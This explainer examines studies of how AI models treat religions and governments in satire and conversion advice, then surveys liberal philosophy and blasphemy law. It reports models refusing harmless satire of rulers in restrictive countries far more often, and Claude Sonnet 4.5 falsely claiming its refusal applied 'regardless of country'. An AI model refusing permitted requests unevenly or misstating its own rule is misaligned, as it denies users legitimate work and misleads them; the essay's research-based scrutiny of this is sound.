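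A model scores zero if it encourages every change equally or discourages every change equally. Israelsen and colleagues regard both positions as coherent, and they measure general encouragement separately. On that measure, Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions, while the other companies' models tended to encourage them. Because the formula uses absolute differences, random variation in the answers will push the score above zero even for a fair model. In this study, however, the differences between religions were far too large and consistent to be random.

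All 20 models favoured Catholicism, meaning they were more supportive of joining it than of leaving it, and all 20 disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses. On average the models also favoured the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model would support leaving were 103% higher for atheism and 58% higher for the Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that it would support joining were 17% lower for atheism and 67% lower for the Jehovah's Witnesses.

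These results differ from the pattern in the refusal tests. Models closely protect Islam from jokes and insults, but here it came out near the middle, with joining and leaving treated about equally on average. Atheists do poorly in both kinds of test. However, atheism is "disfavoured" here only in the sense that the models supported becoming an atheist less than ceasing to be one, and they were fairly supportive of both.

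Averages over 20 models also hide some sharp disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT 5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max strongly disfavoured it, and these preferences roughly cancelled out. Grok 4.20 favoured atheism and agnosticism, while most other models leaned the opposite way. It had by far the highest asymmetry, and it used strongly encouraging or discouraging language in more than a fifth of its answers for every religion. Of six models the researchers examined closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew the fewest distinctions between religions.

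Grok 4 did well in the humour test, showing hardly any difference between religious identities in what it refused, but the later Grok 4.20 showed the largest differences in what it advised. The comparison is loose because the versions and tasks differ, but it is a reason to doubt that a model which refuses little will be even-handed in what it writes.

Some unequal treatment is fair. When a Jewish user considered joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned failed prophecies and the psychological harm that leaving the group later could cause. A well-informed friend might do the same, and a model that left out these points to treat religions equally would be less useful. Israelsen and colleagues accept this, and point out that religions differ in how much they demand of members and in whether they accept converts.

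That defence works less well for Buddhism. The facts about Buddhism are the same for every model, so they can't explain why some models favour it and others don't. Differences between models, including in how each one treated particular religions, accounted for 36% of the variation in scores. The researchers think much of this comes from the training developers add after a model has learned from raw text. Disagreement among the people who rate training answers is one possible source.

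The scoring is reliable enough to detect large differences but not small ones. Six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT 5.4, which did the scoring and was also one of the models tested, was within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. It differed from them by an average of 0.8 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, which often suggested combining the old faith with the new. None of the scores measure whether a model includes religious perspectives in its everyday advice.

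Models' tone used to be biased against Muslims. Israelsen and colleagues recount that researchers in 2021 found GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, mentioned violence in 66% of its completions of sentences about Muslims, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. Developers had good reason to train later models not to do this. That training may explain some of today's extra caution about Muslims, though none of the tests described here was designed to check.

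### Satire of rulers and governments

Researchers testing political mockery, unlike those testing religious mockery, must choose whether to target a politician, a government or an ideology. The Oversight Board chose rulers and governments. Its researchers selected four targets in each of ten jurisdictions: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. In March 2026 they asked ten models for a satirical limerick about each target and a protest flyer criticising it. Five of the jurisdictions actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers repeated every request five times. Including responses to five other questions about opinions and violence,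 they collected 13,524 usable answers.

The models refused 14% of the limericks and flyers about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, so the user was not subject to any of the laws in question. The Oversight Board gives separate figures for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
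|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Another table in the study has different figures for some of these models, so small differences between rows mean little. But it is clear enough that five of the eight models refused far more often when the target was an authority that punishes criticism, and three did not. The two Gemini models come from the same company, but only one of them showed this pattern, so a company's published rules can't be the whole explanation.

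A model that refuses selectively may still describe itself as neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, but wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. In one refusal, it said it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro was more open about the distinction in one refusal, where it cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. As the Oversight Board warns, such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused. They can also mislead a user who sees only the refusal into thinking that the rule applies to everyone.

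Some of this caution is defensible. Someone carrying a flyer for a protest in China could be arrested, and responses from several models mentioned that risk. Models did refuse requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. Caution is harder to justify for a limerick that a user in Australia may never show to anyone.

The law is probably not the only influence. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Models may be avoiding subjects that are sensitive in China, or that are treated as delicate in much of their training text. The Oversight Board looked only at outputs and says it can't tell whether the cause was training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that AI companies did not immediately respond when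 the Associated Press asked them about the study.

When the researchers asked for opinions, models refused 41% of the time for both kinds of jurisdiction, but their answers differed. Models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, usually because of the danger and not because they approved of the government. Some models avoided the question almost entirely. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and the Claude models often gave facts or several perspectives when users asked for a yes or no. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models nearly always gave an opinion.

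The study is about rulers, so it can't show whether models protect Marxism or conservatism as systems of belief. It does suggest a mechanism that could also apply to religion, though the Oversight Board did not test this. If models learn from laws against insulting a king, or from the cautious writing that such laws produce, they might learn from blasphemy laws in the same way. They would then be more reluctant to mock Muhammad than Joseph Smith, even for users in countries where mocking either is legal.

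### What the tests leave out

The refusal tests above deal mainly with attacks on people, whereas the argument about the limericks is mostly about attacks on beliefs. A model may refuse to call Muslims stupid more often than it refuses to call Christians stupid, and still criticise the Quran as readily as the Bible. It could also treat insults to the two groups alike but criticise one book more readily than the other. A few of Kim and colleagues' templates come closer to beliefs, because they ask for jokes about the target's cultural customs or traditions, but the refusal rates combine them with templates for jokes about hairstyles, laziness and spending habits.

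None of these tests uses the same mocking request for both a religion and a political or moral creed. Three include atheists, but none compares Marxists or vegans with Muslims or Christians. So there is good evidence that models have treated religious groups unequally, but almost none on whether they protect religion more than politics or ethics. A test with the five limericks would address that directly if it used many requests of each kind.

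Such a test would also have to catch softened answers, in which a model writes a gentler joke than the user asked for without saying so. Kim and colleagues used a grading scheme that has a category for these answers.

The refusal tests of religious groups are also limited because they used older models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which developers have since replaced. Refusal behaviour can change quickly, as it did when refusals nearly disappeared between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The tests were also in English, and an Arabic or Hindi speaker might get different results. Tang describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it answered that China is not generally considered one, while in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition.

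Newer models and more languages would not solve the last problem, because some requests have no exact counterpart. Many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad, even a respectful one, while Christians have painted Jesus for centuries. Requests for a respectful portrait of each man have matching wording, but only the portrait of Muhammad breaks a religious prohibition. If a model draws Jesus and declines to draw Muhammad, a tester who pairs requests by wording will record unequal treatment.

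The tester could instead match the requests by how offensive believers would find them, and compare the portrait of Muhammad with, say, an obscene picture of Jesus. But the requests would then be for different kinds of picture, and the tester would have to estimate how much each would offend. That would build an offence-based standard into the test.

Satirical verse has the same difficulty in a milder form. A limerick about Muhammad's marriages can be closely matched with one about Joseph Smith, who also had many wives, but not with one about Jesus. Veganism has no comparably revered founder, so a tester would have to mock something else, such as the belief that eating meat is wrong. These choices can change the size of the gap, but readers can at least judge whether the pairs are fair if the tester publishes the full list of requests.

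## Why do liberal philosophers object to protecting believers' feelings?

A tester who matches requests by how much they would upset believers must assume that the more mockery upsets believers, the more wrong it is. Liberal philosophers disagree about this. Some count believers' distress as a reason against an insult, though freedom of expression often outweighs it. Others give the distress no weight, even when they think the insult was wrong.

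### Feinberg's case for counting offence

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the most thorough case for treating offence as a reason for criminal bans in *Offense to Others*, the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988). Many liberals follow John Stuart Mill in thinking that the law exists mainly to stop people harming one another, but Feinberg thought this left out offence. Under his offence principle, there is always a good, though not necessarily sufficient, reason for a criminal ban if it would probably prevent serious offence to others and no equally effective measure has fewer drawbacks. By offence he meant a wide range of unpleasant states, including disgust, shock, embarrassment and affront to a person's beliefs.

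In *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (2018), the philosopher Robert Simpson disagrees with Feinberg's conclusion that the state may regulate some offensive conduct, but explains why liberals find it hard to reject. Liberal states already regulate nuisances such as a neighbour's drumming or a rancid smell, which may do no lasting damage but stop the people next door from sleeping or working. Feinberg argued that offence is similar because it takes over a person's attention. If he is right, leaving offence unregulated also restricts somebody's freedom.

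Feinberg asks the reader to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment. In some of his stories, nearby passengers eat vomit, perform sex acts with an animal or mutilate a corpse. They don't touch or threaten anyone, yet most readers would want somebody to stop them. In a milder story, a young man sits down opposite in a T-shirt with a cartoon of Christ on the cross and a flippant caption. A devout passenger could get off, but would then miss the appointment.

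Feinberg wanted legislators to weigh the distress against the value of the conduct, and to consider how easily each side could avoid the other, as Simester and von Hirsch (2002) explain in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*. The table applies his main factors to the T-shirt and to a limerick about Muhammad that a user requests in a private conversation. The entries are illustrative judgements, not Feinberg's own.

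| Factor | T-shirt on a bus | Limerick in a private conversation |
|---|---|---|
| How many people feel the affront, and how strongly | A few passengers, some of them strongly | Nobody who reads it, unless the user shares it |
| How easily they can avoid it | With difficulty until the next stop | Very easily |
| How much the conduct matters to the person doing it | Probably little | Varies |
| Whether that person could do it elsewhere with less offence | Yes | Hardly |
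| Social value | Some, as an expression of opinion | Some, as an expression of opinion |

Feinberg held that an opinion can never be offensive enough in itself to outweigh the case for letting people express it, but that an offensive manner of expression might justify a restriction in some contexts. On his view, no legislator could ban the limerick for what it says about Muhammad, though the police might stop someone shouting it through a megaphone outside a mosque.

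He was also sceptical of bare-knowledge offence. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare sets for discussion, he argues that people who want to punish harmless conduct they never witness must rely on either the offence principle or legal moralism, the view that the state may punish conduct simply for being immoral. The offence principle helps them little, because an unseen act intrudes on them much less than the scenes on the bus. Legal moralism would support a ban, but their feelings would no longer be the reason for it.

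The nuisance analogy is weakest for the kind of offence that matters most here, which Feinberg called profound offence. Billingham and Bonotti's *Introduction* to a collection of papers on hateful and offensive speech quotes his definition of it as offence that people feel "on grounds quite independent of its effect on oneself". A passenger who objects to a smell wants it to go away, whereas a Muslim who objects to a verse about Muhammad usually thinks that somebody has wronged Muhammad, and would think so even if the verse had not interrupted anything they were doing. Feinberg himself concluded that nuisance law was an inadequate model for profound offence.

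### Does the offence have to be reasonable?

Feinberg did not require people to have good reasons for taking offence. He thought it would be "dangerous and distinctly contrary to liberal principles" for officials to decide which feelings are reasonable. Simester and von Hirsch think this would justify too many bans. If enough people became sufficiently irritated by beggars, Feinberg's principle could justify a ban on begging, even though beggars may have no other way to live.

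Simester and von Hirsch propose that offensive conduct must also be a wrong before the law punishes it. Suppose somebody finds a stranger's garish orange tie unbearable. The irritation is real, but the stranger has done nothing to deserve blame, and criminal punishment implies blame. The objector needs a further reason, which could be that the tie was a deliberate insult, since people have a claim not to be demeaned on purpose. Simester and von Hirsch would therefore count offence at an insult, but not every dislike that people describe as offence.

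Simpson replies that this doesn't help with the disputes that cause the most trouble. People can agree that flashing is wrong, but they disagree deeply about whether harsh religious satire is, which is why it leads to conflict. A state that restricts only the satire that wrongs believers has to take a side in that disagreement.

In *Taking Profound Offence Seriously* (2020), the political theorist Raphael Cohen-Almagor would restrict speech only when it profoundly and directly damages people's sensibilities and undermines their dignity, especially when the speaker intends this and the targets cannot avoid it. He gives no weight to a racist's distress at seeing a white woman hold hands with a black man, because the origin of that distress is morally deficient.

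Few liberals would disagree with him about the racist. But the same method must also apply to a Muslim appalled by a limerick, a Marxist by a joke about the victims of fascism and a vegan by a recipe for veal. An authority that counts every sincere feeling must also count the racist's. If it counts only justified feelings, it has to decide whether Muhammad deserves reverence and whether calves have rights. Liberal neutrality was meant to keep the state out of those questions.

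George Letsas, a legal philosopher, thinks religious offence should not be weighed against free speech at all. In *Is there a right not to be offended in one's religious beliefs?*, he points out that weighing two things implies that both have value. Someone who breaks a lunch date to rush to an injured relative has done the right thing, but should still apologise to the friend. If religious offence counts in the same way, then each time free speech wins, the state should regret the believers' distress and look for ways to prevent more of it. Letsas sees no reason for the state to do so. He accepts that the state may restrict speech that is very likely to cause violence or severe psychological harm, but the reason is then the violence or harm, not the religious offence.

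### What believers object to

The political theorist Peter Jones has written about offence to believers since *Blasphemy, Offensiveness and Law* (1980). Unlike Letsas, he thinks people often have a moral reason not to ridicule what others hold sacred. But he doubts that offence is the reason, or that believers think it is.

One of his arguments concerns how people phrase their complaints in a society with conflicting beliefs. It runs roughly as follows:

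1. A complaint that a work insults God will persuade only people who already believe in that God.
2. People of any belief can understand a complaint that a work has caused distress.
3. Believers who want support from outsiders therefore have an incentive to describe a wrong against God as an injury to their own feelings.
4. So the fact that believers complain of offence is weak evidence that their own distress is what they object to.

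Jones's example in 1980 was Mary Whitehouse, a British campaigner who took *Gay News* to court over a poem about Jesus. She agreed that blasphemy law should aim to prevent offence, but she explained her own action by saying, "I simply had to protect Our Lord."

Jones generalises the point in RE:ONLINE's *Religion and freedom of expression*, a short statement of his views. He writes that believers are typically preoccupied with the wrongness of what someone said or did rather than with their own unpleasant feelings. A thought experiment supports him. Suppose a drug could remove all distress at religious mockery without changing anyone's beliefs. If distress were the problem, a government could settle the dispute by handing out the drug and letting the mockery continue, but most devout people would probably find that offer insulting.

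Jones's argument shows only that a law against causing distress would not address believers' main grievance. A legislator could still decide that their distress matters, just as the police may reasonably care about a burglary victim's sleepless nights even though he complains only about the theft.

Protecting feelings would also give believers little. Most people who object to a blasphemous book have not read it, so theirs is bare-knowledge offence, which comes from merely knowing that the book exists, and Feinberg's principle barely covers it. Jones thinks believers should worry about resting their case on such weak grounds. A publisher can answer a complaint about distress by putting a warning on the cover, but that does nothing for someone who thinks the book wrongs a prophet.

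Jones adds that offence is too easy to claim and too indiscriminate. In his view, people who demand silence because a remark offends them are saying little more than that they dislike it. People also *take* offence, sometimes unreasonably, and he warns that riots and killings don't reliably show how much offence people feel or are right to feel.

### Unequal protection for different faiths

Jones's most important argument for present purposes is that protecting feelings would protect different faiths unequally. Set out in steps, it runs:

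1. If offence is the reason for restricting attacks on beliefs, then the more readily or deeply a group takes offence, the more protection its beliefs should receive.
2. Religious groups differ in their offence sensitivity.
3. So an offence-based rule would protect some faiths more than others.
4. It is unfair for a faith to receive more protection merely because its followers take offence more readily.
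5. So offence is the wrong reason for restricting attacks on beliefs.

Jones illustrates this with two cases. In September 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published twelve cartoons of Muhammad, and dozens of people died in the riots that followed. The British musical *Jerry Springer: The Opera* (2003) upset many Christians with its portrayal of God, Jesus and Mary, but the reaction was much milder. Jones thinks Christians had at least as much to complain about as Muslims did, and that the cartoonists had a clearer purpose that might justify what they did. He then imagines the musical with Muhammad in place of Christ and everything else the same. Anyone who goes by offence might have to say that the BBC, which broadcast the original, would have had a stronger reason not to broadcast this version, and Jones thinks that would be wrong.

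The paired requests in his thought experiment are not perfectly matched. As with portraits of the two men, only the version with Muhammad would break a religious prohibition, however calmly Muslims reacted. The reaction to the cartoons is also an unreliable measure because some of the anger was about pictures that the cartoonists had not drawn. Simpson recounts that a few people sent Muslim groups in Europe and the Middle East a dossier that mixed the cartoons with more extreme images the newspaper had never published.

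Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute, because unequal treatment is often fair. A hospital spends more on the very ill than on the slightly ill, and nobody thinks it fails to treat them as equals. If mockery injures Muslims more than vegans, Muslims may need more protection.

Cohen-Almagor's main example is the assembly that a small Nazi party announced in 1977 in Skokie, a suburb of Chicago where hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived. Psychological studies had found survivors extremely vulnerable to reminders of what the Nazis had done to them. Some liberals argue that listeners can choose how to respond to speech, but Cohen-Almagor answers that some people feel the pain too immediately to choose. The survivors clearly deserved more consideration than a resident who merely found the uniforms ugly.

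But the survivors' vulnerability came from persecution, not from a doctrine about swastikas. People of any religion can recognise it as an injury, and a survivor would presumably be glad to be rid of the memories. Belief-based offence, by contrast, depends on a conviction the believer endorses. A devout Muslim doesn't regard reverence for Muhammad as an affliction and would not want to lose it.

Liberals often reply on this basis that people bear some responsibility for the demands their beliefs create. Rawls compared a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines. He thought the second person had no claim to a larger income, because citizens can be expected to adjust their aims to a fair share of resources. Letsas applies a similar idea to religion. He considers the objection that believers bear a heavier burden because they can't simply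 revise their faith, whereas satirists can always find another subject. He replies that treating believers' convictions as accidents that happened to them would disrespect them as rational agents.

Letsas probably makes revising one's faith sound too easy. Few people decide what to believe, and someone who grew up in a devout family can't choose to stop feeling horror at blasphemy. The comparison with wine may also seem insulting to people who regard their faith as a duty rather than a taste. But the reply depends only on the claim that people who stand by a conviction should not expect others to bear all its burdens, not on belief being voluntary. Believers are responsible for only part of those burdens, so an employer might reasonably rearrange shifts for a Muslim who fasts, since this barely inconveniences anyone else. A general ban on mocking Muhammad, however, takes something important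 from everyone who wants to mock him.

The case is harder when the people offended also face discrimination. Matteo Bonotti and Jonathan Seglow argue that repeated religious insults can undermine the self-respect of minorities who already suffer structural injustice, and that these insults wrong them even when directed at beliefs rather than believers. On this view, the same joke might wrong Muslims in Denmark but not Christians there. Muslims would receive more protection because they had suffered a greater injury, not because they had protested more loudly.

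Uwe Steinhoff criticises this argument in *For Free Speech, “Religious Offense,” and “Undermining Self-Respect”*. He notes that Bonotti and Seglow present the effect on self-respect as a hypothesis and offer no evidence for it. He finds it patronising to assume that minorities are too frail to withstand ridicule. He also denies that damaging someone's self-respect is always wrong. For example, if a boxer stakes his self-respect on being unbeatable, an opponent who beats him does him no wrong.

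Steinhoff is right that the hypothesis needs evidence, but his example of the boxer doesn't settle the matter. The boxer agreed to the contest and lost at something he chose to be judged on. An immigrant who hears daily that no sane person could hold her religion has not agreed to this, and she may find it harder to get others to take her seriously as a citizen. If research confirmed an effect of this kind, it would justify some unequal protection, but not a rule based on offence. Protection would depend on a group's disadvantage and the damage done to its members, however much or little they complained. The objection therefore doesn't refute premise 4, which rules out unequal protection only when the reason is how readily people take offence.

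### Preferences about how other people live

Dworkin offers another reason for giving some feelings no weight. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguishes personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, about what others should have or do. Suppose a city can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Swimmers want the pool so that they can use it, and some people who never swim want it because they admire athletes. Dworkin thinks officials who count the admirers' wishes fail to treat everyone as equals, since theatregoers then lose out partly because others think less of their way of life.

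A Muslim's wish not to read a limerick about Muhammad is a personal preference, and a warning or a separate website can satisfy it. The wish that nobody should write one is an external preference, since it concerns what other people do. If a government restricts satire because enough people hold the second wish, satirists lose some of their freedom on the basis of how others think they should use it.

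Distress is harder to classify because the feeling belongs to the believer but depends on the believer's views about what others may say. Dworkin discussed a similar case, in which a white student prefers white classmates. The student wants this for himself, but would not want it without certain views about black people. Dworkin regarded such preferences as parasitic on external preferences and thought they corrupt the calculation in the same way.

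Dworkin can answer the objection that all laws depend on views about how others should behave. Supporters of a ban on dogfighting do want to stop other people from holding dogfights, but the ban is justified by the suffering of the dogs, not by the number of people who dislike dogfights. In the same way, believers remain free to argue that mocking a prophet is wrong, and others should judge the argument on its merits. On Dworkin's account, legislators may not treat the strength of believers' wishes as a reason in itself. His conclusion about speech, which Simpson quotes, was that "the essence of negative liberty is freedom to offend".

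The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case, a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose. A government that added up feelings and maximised total happiness would sacrifice everyone else to it. In a version about offence, a group might feel such agony at hearing its beliefs contradicted that no benefit to its critics could outweigh it, and everyone else would have to stop contradicting those beliefs.

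William Edmundson brought Nozick's utility monster into the debate about religious satire in *Charlie Hebdo Meets Utility Monster* (2016), written after the massacre at the French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo. His wider subject is how a tolerant society can tolerate intolerant groups while keeping to its principles, and he finds that two of Rawls's solutions are hard to reconcile. The Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, has applied Nozick's idea to laws that protect feelings, warning that aggrieved groups would compete endlessly over whose feelings were hurt more.

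No real religious group is a utility monster, and the comparison can sound dehumanising when the group is a minority. Nor is it an objection to Feinberg's view, since he did not simply add up feelings and refused to let offence outweigh the expression of an opinion. But it does count against any rule that would restrict an opinion once the offence passed some threshold. Such a rule would give a group more power over others' speech the more its members suffered, or said they suffered, and outsiders can't easily check how much they suffer. Cohen-Almagor wants psychologists to assess how severe an offence is, which might expose some exaggeration, but sincere distress would still give the group this power.

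### Could protecting feelings increase offence?

All of these arguments take people's sensitivities as given. Simpson thinks that rules against causing offence help to create the sensitivities they respond to. He accepts Feinberg's premise that offence can limit a person's freedom, but objects that the offence principle may defeat its own purpose.

He starts by distinguishing raw from processed offence. Raw offence is an immediate aversion, such as the shock of unexpectedly seeing a stranger's genitals. Processed offence lasts longer and depends on what a person takes the event to mean. Someone who sees a footballer's shorts tear may soon forget it, but if a man exposes himself to her deliberately, she will probably stay angry for much longer, although the sight is much the same.

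Culture influences how people get from the first reaction to the second. In societies with strict ranks, people learn to resent disrespect from their inferiors, and in very nationalistic ones they learn to resent slights against soldiers. Simpson argues that people also learn from the law. When offence is grounds for punishment, they learn that their hurt feelings are important and that others should do something about them. Someone who might have shrugged off an insult then has a reason to dwell on it. Simpson thinks the law nudges people towards one way of interpreting a reaction they already had, not that they fake their feelings or decide to have them.

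He argues that laws against noise have not made people more sensitive to it because a piercing sound disturbs people in almost any culture, whereas what offends them varies widely between cultures. He also compares religious offence with sexual harassment. Laws against harassment may well have made victims angrier about it, and he thinks that is good, because harassment is a serious wrong that victims used to play down. Greater anger at religious mockery would also be good if everyone agreed that it was a serious wrong, but people disagree about that.

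Simpson's mechanism is a conjecture. He calls it "at least partly hostage to empirical fortune" and cites no measurements of his own. Cohen-Almagor dismisses his discussion as unsatisfactory. The opposite effect is also plausible, since people who know the law is on their side may calm down sooner than people who feel ignored. Simpson acknowledges that even if he is right about the mechanism, a law might deter more offence than it creates.

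Researchers could test Simpson's account by surveying the same people before and after a country adopts or repeals a law against religious insult, and comparing them with people in a similar country whose law did not change. Britain abolished its blasphemy offence in 2008, so if Simpson is right, British Christians should since have become somewhat less inclined to dwell on insults to their faith, other things being equal. The law's effect would be hard to isolate, though, because governments tend to pass such laws when tensions are already rising, and religious belief in Britain was changing for many other reasons.

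An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could show everyone the same mocking verse, tell a randomly chosen half that the authorities remove material that offends people, and measure everyone's feelings immediately and a week later. Simpson's account predicts little difference at first and a larger one later. The researchers would need to ask about feelings rather than count complaints, because complaints will rise whenever people have somewhere to send them, even if nobody feels worse.

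Simpson's argument is compatible with concern for minorities. He points out that some scorn for a person's religion amounts to harassment, threats or vilification, and that the state can restrict these as harms. If a government ran a campaign to reduce conflict over offence, he would not want it simply to tell minorities to take offence less easily.

### Respect for people as holders of beliefs

Jones defends part of the believers' complaint without appealing to their feelings. He starts from the respect people owe one another as human beings. Most liberals agree that this respect includes recognising everyone's right to hold the beliefs they find compelling and to live by them. Jones argues that anyone who takes this respect seriously also has a reason not to vilify or ridicule other people's most cherished beliefs, unless a stronger reason overrides it. He thinks people should give some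 weight to others' beliefs about what is wrong, simply because others hold them.

In principle, this applies to any belief that people cherish. A committed vegan or Marxist has the same claim as a Christian, whether or not mockery upsets them, and a group gains nothing by protesting more loudly. But a group's protection can still depend on what it believes. A religion that forbids pictures of its prophet gives outsiders one more thing to take into account than a religion that allows such pictures. Jones's claim that respect would treat the two versions of the musical alike is therefore open to question on his own principle. Some inequality remains, but it is smaller than under an offence-based rule because it depends on what people consider wrong and not on how upset they become.

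Jones sets tight limits on what respect requires. Beliefs conflict, so anyone who professes one implicitly criticises others, and it would make no sense to ask people to stop. Serious criticism is not disrespectful, even though a careful argument against the Quran's divine origin could damage Islam more than any joke. Jones also thinks some beliefs are so absurd or depraved that nobody needs to hold back when attacking them. Respect counts most against gratuitous attacks, which serve no serious purpose.

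These limits build on a distinction that Jones drew earlier, in *Respecting Beliefs and Rebuking Rushdie* (1990), when many Muslims condemned Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* as blasphemous. He separated a strong principle of respect, which would limit criticism of what people believe, from a weak one, which would limit only the manner of that criticism. He found the strong principle untenable. He thought the weak one had more moral appeal but was too risky and indeterminate to set the limits of the law.

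Whether an attack is judged gratuitous depends largely on who is judging. Letsas argues that provocation can be part of what makes a joke or a work of art valuable, and that people who don't share the sense of humour are badly placed to see this. He adds that believers often disagree about what is insulting. A gay Christian may welcome the statement "Jesus was gay", which another Christian finds blasphemous. Jones concedes that satire and art, which cause most of the disputes, need more nuanced judgement than academic criticism, but he sees no alternative to applying the same criteria to both.

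For that reason Jones offers the principle as a guide to conduct, not a basis for legislation. He thinks the law is too clumsy and might silence things that ought to be said. Journalists, politicians and satirists should consider for themselves whether respect ought to temper what they are legally free to say. The political theorist Christian Rostbøll reaches a similar position. In Billingham and Bonotti's summary, he argues that a cartoonist who respects other people's pursuit of their own ends will sometimes censor himself, even where no law requires it. Two conscientious editors could apply such a principle to the same cartoon and decide differently, and neither Jones nor Rostbøll would want the state to overrule them.

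## What happened when laws protected religious feelings?

England's secular courts could punish blasphemy from the 17th century until 2008, and Austria, Poland, India and many other countries still punish insults to religion. Their lawmakers had to decide whose beliefs to protect and what counts as an injury. People who write content rules for AI models face similar decisions, although breaking these laws could lead to a fine or prison rather than a refused request.

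### One faith, every faith or none

The English offence of blasphemy began as protection for a church, not for anyone's feelings. Hale (2025), in *Religious rights and freedom of speech*, recounts that a 17th-century chief justice justified it by saying that the Church of England was part of the law of the land. In the 19th century, judges narrowed the offence to contemptuous or scurrilous attacks, so writers could promote atheism or argue against Christianity if they did so decently. No other religion had this protection.

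By the 1970s lawyers thought the offence of blasphemy was obsolete, because nobody had faced prosecution since 1922. Then Mary Whitehouse privately prosecuted *Gay News* over a poem in which a Roman centurion has sex with the dead Christ. A jury convicted the publisher and the editor by ten votes to two. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by three to two that the prosecution did not have to prove an intention to blaspheme. Lord Scarman, in the majority, thought a plural society should protect everyone's religious beliefs from ridicule and contempt.

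The Law Commission, a public body that recommends reforms of English law, reviewed the offence of blasphemy in 1981 and identified four reasons for having one. The first was to protect religion itself, but a state that no longer asserts the truth of any faith can hardly use criminal law for that. The second was to protect society from the effects of disrespect for religion. The Commission replied that reasoned criticism can undermine a religion more effectively than abuse does, and nobody proposed to ban reasoned criticism. It found the third reason, protecting believers' feelings, the most persuasive, though not decisive. Hale asks why reverence for God should have this protection when reverence for a flag, a monarch or a football team does not. The fourth reason was to prevent disorder, which she thinks public order law already does.

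The Commission changed its mind twice. Its 1981 paper provisionally favoured abolishing the offence without replacing it. Most of the 1,800 responses opposed this, and the Church of England wanted an offence that covered all religions. The main Christian, Jewish and Islamic organisations replied, but Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists did not. After a change of members, the Commission drafted a report recommending a new offence of injuring religious feelings, which would cover every religion without defining religion. Three new members then joined and opposed the draft, and the final report of 1985 recommended abolition by three votes to two. Hale, who later became president of the UK Supreme Court, was one of the three, so she is describing events she took part in.

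Parliament did nothing for two decades. In the meantime, a British Muslim tried to prosecute Salman Rushdie for blasphemy over *The Satanic Verses*, and the High Court confirmed in 1990 that the offence protected only Christianity. Billingham and Bonotti count this breach of liberal neutrality among the reasons for the eventual repeal. By then the law was little use to Christians either. An attempt to prosecute the head of the BBC over *Jerry Springer: The Opera* failed, partly because other statutes gave theatre and broadcasting special protection.

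In 2006, two years before it abolished the offence of blasphemy, Parliament passed the Racial and Religious Hatred Act, which protects people instead of doctrines. The act makes it a crime to use threatening words or behaviour with the intention of stirring up hatred against people defined by their religious belief or lack of it. It therefore protects atheists as much as Catholics, but doesn't cover groups defined by political or moral beliefs, such as Marxists or vegans. The act expressly leaves people free to ridicule, insult or abuse a religion.

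The new law left some inequality between religions. *Freedom of Expression and Hatred of Religion* compares the new offence with the older one of stirring up racial hatred. The racial offence also covers abusive and insulting words, and words likely to stir up hatred even if the speaker doesn't intend it. It protects Jews and Sikhs because English courts treat them as ethnic groups, while Muslims and Christians have only the narrower religious offence. The article recommends bringing the two offences closer together, since calm propaganda can stir up hatred without threatening anybody. Parliament had narrowed the religious offence to address free speech concerns from critics such as the comedian Rowan Atkinson, who objected that the original bill would stop people ridiculing religious ideas.

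Ireland tried the extension that England had rejected. A 2009 statute punished material that was grossly abusive or insulting about matters sacred to any religion, if it outraged a substantial number of that religion's followers and the publisher intended it to. The rule was almost purely offence-based, and it led to no convictions. In 2017 the police looked into a television interview in which the actor Stephen Fry had called God capricious and mean-minded. Irish newspapers reported that the police dropped the matter because they could not find enough outraged people. In a 2018 referendum nearly 65% of voters supported removing blasphemy from the constitution, and the statutory offence was repealed in 2020.

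### The prosecution of Hamit Coskun

In February 2025 Hamit Coskun, an atheist from Turkey who had sought asylum in Britain, burned a Quran outside the Turkish consulate in London while shouting abuse of Islam. A man threatened to kill him, then left and returned with a knife and attacked him. Prosecutors charged Coskun with disorderly behaviour likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress, aggravated by hostility towards Muslims. According to Humanists UK's *CPS appeals ‘not guilty’ verdict of man who burned Quran* (2025), a London magistrates' court convicted him that June. Humanists UK warned that the prosecutors' appeal against his later acquittal risked bringing back blasphemy law "by the back door".

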